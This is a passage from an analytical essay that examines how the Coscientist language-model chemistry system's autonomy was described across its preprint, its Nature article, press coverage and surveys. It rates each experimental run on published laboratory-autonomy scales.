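The phrase is much less useful for describing a single run, because it does not specify which steps were autonomous and would fit almost any experiment with a language model and a robot. For the palladium work, plain "semi-autonomous" would have been more informative, and "autonomous planning with manual plate handling" would have been better still.

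### "No human decision-making was involved"

The team claims autonomy in the same passage where it admits that people moved the plates. It seems to mean that people carried things but did not choose what to do.

The published record of the coupling run largely supports the paper's account of Coscientist's autonomy. The Planner chose the reagents from those provided, calculated the amounts and wrote the code. Stoughton adds that it found and corrected its heater–shaker mistake "without prompting from humans". The hint about colours came in the dye test, so it does not count against the claim. The one weak point is that somebody may have chosen which of the Planner's varying plans to send to the robot.

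The claim of autonomy is wrong if it covers the whole experiment. People chose the two reactions, the equipment and the available reagents, and they judged the outcome. Stoughton says Boiko analysed the samples and found signs of both reactions, a detail missing from the preprint. Deciding whether a product has formed is part of the science, even when the answer is fairly obvious.

In the preprint's discussion of broader impacts, Boiko and colleagues expect researchers to concentrate on interpreting results and refining hypotheses while the system handles the experimental process. Their later claim about autonomy would be more exact if they had written that nobody chose the reagents, amounts or commands after the Planner received its request.

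### "Successful reaction optimization"

To optimise a reaction, a chemist changes the conditions over several rounds, using each result to choose the next conditions. Optimisation is a reasonable description of the lookup test with published yields, but not of the reactions that the robot ran. A reader who knows that Coscientist ran palladium couplings on a robot could easily assume that the claim of successful optimisation refers to those couplings.

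The preprint's wording was less likely to cause this confusion. Boiko and colleagues list three tasks in its abstract, not including the lookup test, and call the most complex "the successful performance of catalyzed cross-coupling reactions", which fits the OT-2 run. In the later version, with more tasks to summarise, they highlighted optimisation.

### What changed between the preprint and the article

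The team was more candid in the *Nature* article than in the preprint. They added the statement about moving plates by hand, acknowledged in the main text that the dye test required a guiding prompt, and put "(semi-)" in front of "autonomous", where the preprint's abstract had described "autonomous design, planning, and execution". Peer review may have prompted some of these changes. The correction was partial, because the article also contains the unqualified phrase "autonomously designs, plans and performs".

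Another revision went in the opposite direction, changing the preprint's description of the drawing tests from "mostly accurate protocols" to "accurate protocols" in the article. Neither main text explains the change. The team may have repeated the tests with better results, or decided that the mistakes were too small to mention.

Without "mostly", nothing in the article indicates that any drawing program went wrong. In their 2025 review *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, since updated to September 2026, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun ask for reports on autonomous laboratories to include unsuccessful trials and the points where people intervened. They warn that demonstrations that leave out the number of attempts or the failures are vulnerable to survivorship bias. For example, a team could publish the same four good drawings whether it had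 run four programs or ten.

### Announcements and press profiles

Duffy begins the university's announcement by saying that a "non-organic intelligent system" had for the first time designed, planned and executed a chemistry experiment. This claim is hard to defend, and it is broader than Gomes's claim in Stoughton's article, which is about "this complex reaction".

*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) reviews systems that combine laboratory automation with software that selects experiments. One system, from 1988, optimised reactions between phosphotungstic acid and drug molecules. A robotic arm handled the materials, a spectrophotometer followed the reactions, and the system changed the amount of acid or the reaction time to improve the yield. In 2020, a mobile robot performed 688 experiments on light-driven catalysts in eight days, choosing them with a Bayesian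 search. The claim that Coscientist was first therefore has to rest on its use of a general language model that accepts requests in plain English.

In the announcement, Duffy writes that Coscientist executes "the full range of the experimental process" and that automated instruments complete its plans. The announcement does not mention that people moved plates, limited the choice of reagents or supplied a hint. Duffy also claims that the work is "fully traceable and reproducible" because Coscientist documents each step. The logs do make the Planner's decisions unusually easy to follow, but a log of messages cannot show who filled a well or carried a plate. However, Duffy describes a human working with the system and quotes the team on a partnership between people and machines, so the announcement does not present chemists as unnecessary.

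Stoughton's article for the National Science Foundation includes more of the human work. It mentions the chemicals the team supplied, the nudge about colours, the coding mistake and Boiko's analysis. His main error is saying that a robot transferred the plate in the dye test. His opening claim of success "on the first try" also fits poorly with his later statement that the system corrected its code and "tried again".

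Tobias and Wahab recall similar publicity in 2009, when exaggerated headlines appeared about Adam, a system that designed and ran experiments on yeast genes. In response, Bernard Dixon of the American Society for Microbiology pointed out in *Current Biology* that Adam had discovered new knowledge autonomously, but that its conclusions depended on the accurate and extensive biological model people had given it. In the palladium work, people also built their knowledge into the set-up, in the much simpler form of a menu of reagents.

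More recent coverage contains little about the physical work. Scientific American's *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab*, a March 2026 profile, introduces Coscientist as an agent that "turns plain English into physical experiments". In the interview, Gomes uses a more modest analogy, comparing the system to a guide for someone who wants to bake a chocolate cake. The guide finds a recipe, checks the ingredients and equipment, and gives instructions to the person, who bakes the cake.

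Gomes also recalls that the first experiment was a request to draw something cute, and that Coscientist drew a fish. Such recollections are useful, but an interview three years later is not a good substitute for a record of the run. In Stoughton's article, Gomes thought his students were "pulling my leg" when they told him what Coscientist had done. In Scientific American, he has the same reaction to a student's screenshots of the GPT-4 paper, before Coscientist existed. Both may have happened.

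### Scholarly summaries

Some researchers repeat the team's strongest wording almost exactly. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024), a survey of language models for chemistry, describes a system that "can autonomously designs, plans and performs complex experiments". The verb endings appear to come from the *Nature* abstract. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) credits Coscientist with "autonomous ideation and experimentation". "Ideation" goes further than the record of the physical runs, since people chose what to draw, which dyes to identify and which reactions to attempt.

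Other summaries are more careful. *Materials science in the era of large language models* (2024) mentions "the need for manual intervention to execute the experiment" and still calls Coscientist promising. Panapitiya and colleagues write that the Planner breaks down synthesis goals, retrieves documentation and dispatches commands to liquid handlers and cloud laboratories. The verb "dispatches" is accurate whether or not someone had to carry a plate afterwards.

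Mistakes also arise when authors merge separate experiments. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents*, write that for tasks needing a physical device, the agent generates SLL code, transfers it to the device and controls the device. This description resembles the caffeine run, though it omits ECL's software and operators, but it does not match the runs on the OT-2.

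Scripps AI Enablement's *Coscientist (CMU)*, a summary page that lists Gao and colleagues among its references, makes the strongest claim of autonomy. It rates the system "fully autonomous" and credits it with coupling optimisations "end-to-end with no human intervention on the experimental loop". The *Nature* team claimed only that people made no decisions. Moving a plate is an intervention even when it involves no decision, so the newer wording contradicts the article. The physical couplings also had no reported experimental loop.

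Gao and colleagues' work gives little support for this rating. They grade agents from Level 0 to Level 3 on hypotheses, experiments and reasoning, and an agent's overall level is the lowest of the three. In 2024, they wrote that no agent had yet reached Level 2, the level of a scientist's collaborator, so by their account Coscientist could be at most a Level 1 "research assistant".

| Qualification in the *Nature* article | Duffy | Stoughton | Scripps AI Enablement |
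|---|---|---|---|
| People moved plates | Omitted | Omitted, with a robotic transfer in the dye test | Contradicted by "no human intervention" |
| The dye test needed a hint | Omitted | Kept | Omitted |
| The optimisation used existing data | Kept | No mention of the optimisation | Presented as a physical experiment |
| The work was "(semi-)autonomous" | Omitted | Omitted | Changed to "fully autonomous" |

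In their review, Kumar and colleagues wrongly credit Coscientist with "closed-loop optimization" of palladium couplings and list this under physical evidence in a table of verified examples. They seem to have combined the couplings on the OT-2 with the search through published yields. They made this mistake even though they traced their representative numerical claims to primary publications and ask researchers to report which steps the language model performs and which ones other software and instruments perform.

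Tobias and Wahab accurately describe Coscientist as a system that designs and plans experiments and generates code ready to run. But they also present it as the second major published example of a "self-driving cloud lab". That is generous, because Coscientist's caffeine run didn't use results to choose what to test next. In their first example, SAMPLE, software chose protein sequences, a cloud laboratory built and tested the proteins, and the results informed the next choice. After testing less than 2% of the possible combinations, SAMPLE found enzymes that remained stable at temperatures at least 12 °C higher than the starting enzymes did.

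### Placing each run on a scale

*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (2026) notes that people often confuse automation with autonomy. Several groups have proposed scales to make claims of autonomy more precise. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) sorts systems by what people have to do.

In a piecewise system, a person carries the algorithm's choices to the equipment and the equipment's data back to the algorithm. In a semi-closed-loop system, the algorithm and equipment communicate directly, but a person still has to intervene in each round, such as by collecting a measurement or resetting the apparatus. A closed-loop system runs experiments, analyses the data and chooses what to try next without human help. A self-motivated system would also set its own scientific goals, which no system had done when Volk and Abolhasani wrote.

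Tobias and Wahab describe a newer scale, by Tom and colleagues, that rates software and hardware separately. At software level 0, people choose each experiment. At level 1, people set the range of options and a computer chooses among them for a single round. At level 2, the computer chooses over several rounds with feedback, and at level 3 it also sets the range of options. At hardware level 0, experiments are manual. At level 1, single tasks are automated, and at level 2, workflows are automated. At level 3, people in the laboratory only restock, reset and maintain the machines. A grid combines the two ratings into an overall level from 0 to 5.

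Neither group rated Coscientist's individual runs, so the ratings below apply their definitions to the published record.

| Run | Volk and Abolhasani's category | Software | Hardware | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing figures | None, because no data came back | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Finding three dyes | Piecewise or semi-closed-loop, for one round | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Palladium couplings | None, because the loop stopped at the analysis | 1 | 1 | 2 |
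| Caffeine at ECL | None, because there was only one measurement | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimising from existing data | Closed loop, but without equipment | 2 | 0 | 2 |

How the dye test is classified depends on whether software or a person delivered the code and the data. If software delivered both, the test was one round of a semi-closed loop, with a person probably carrying the plate. If a person delivered both, it was piecewise.

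The palladium work and the lookup test both rate Level 2 overall, which hides the most important difference between them. A robot mixed real chemicals in the palladium work, but the Planner had no chance to learn from the result, whereas the lookup test gave the model up to 20 chances to learn without anyone running a reaction. The phrase "closed-loop optimization of palladium couplings" describes an imaginary experiment that combines the lookup test's software rating with the palladium work's hardware rating. That experiment would rate Level 3, higher than either real one.

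The ratings also depend on what counts as a single task. If dispensing, heating and shaking count as an automated workflow instead, the hardware rating for the couplings rises to 2 and the overall level to 3. Levels also differ between scales, so a number means very little without the name of its scale. On the scale in *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* (2025), the same run fits A2, which covers several automated steps with human set-up and supervision. A3 would also require automatic analysis of the product. On Kumar and colleagues' scale, the couplings best fit L3, where machine-written procedures control equipment while a person authorises key steps or handles exceptions, although it is unclear whether anyone authorised the code.

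Some laboratories that needed more manual work than this have been called "self-driving". Tobias and Wahab include a 2022 system for Suzuki couplings that selected from 924 combinations of 11 pairs of starting materials, seven catalysts, three solvents, two bases and two temperatures. People had to dispense its liquids, load its vials and analyse its products. Coscientist's OT-2 dispensed its own liquids, though the Planner had only 32 combinations to choose from. The team's use of "autonomous" was therefore not unusually loose by the standards of the field.

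Tobias and Wahab would probably not mind the manual plate handling much either. They argue that software autonomy matters more for scientific progress, because laboratory robots rarely do anything that a person could not. On this view, the retellings' worst omission is the optimisation's use of existing data, because leaving that out makes the Planner seem to have learned from reactions it ran itself. But the manual plate handling matters more to someone deciding whether a laboratory can run overnight.

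A high level of autonomy also does not guarantee good results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends reporting autonomy separately from reliability, capability, scientific significance and risk. For example, removing the remaining people from the caffeine run would have raised its autonomy rating but would not have kept air out of the instrument.

Volk and Abolhasani also recommend reporting how long a system has run with and without assistance. Their own droplet reactor, for example, ran for up to a month without stopping or cleaning when a person replaced an ingredient that spoiled within two days of preparation. Without that help, it ran for two days. The main text of Boiko and colleagues' preprint contains no comparable figures for the OT-2.
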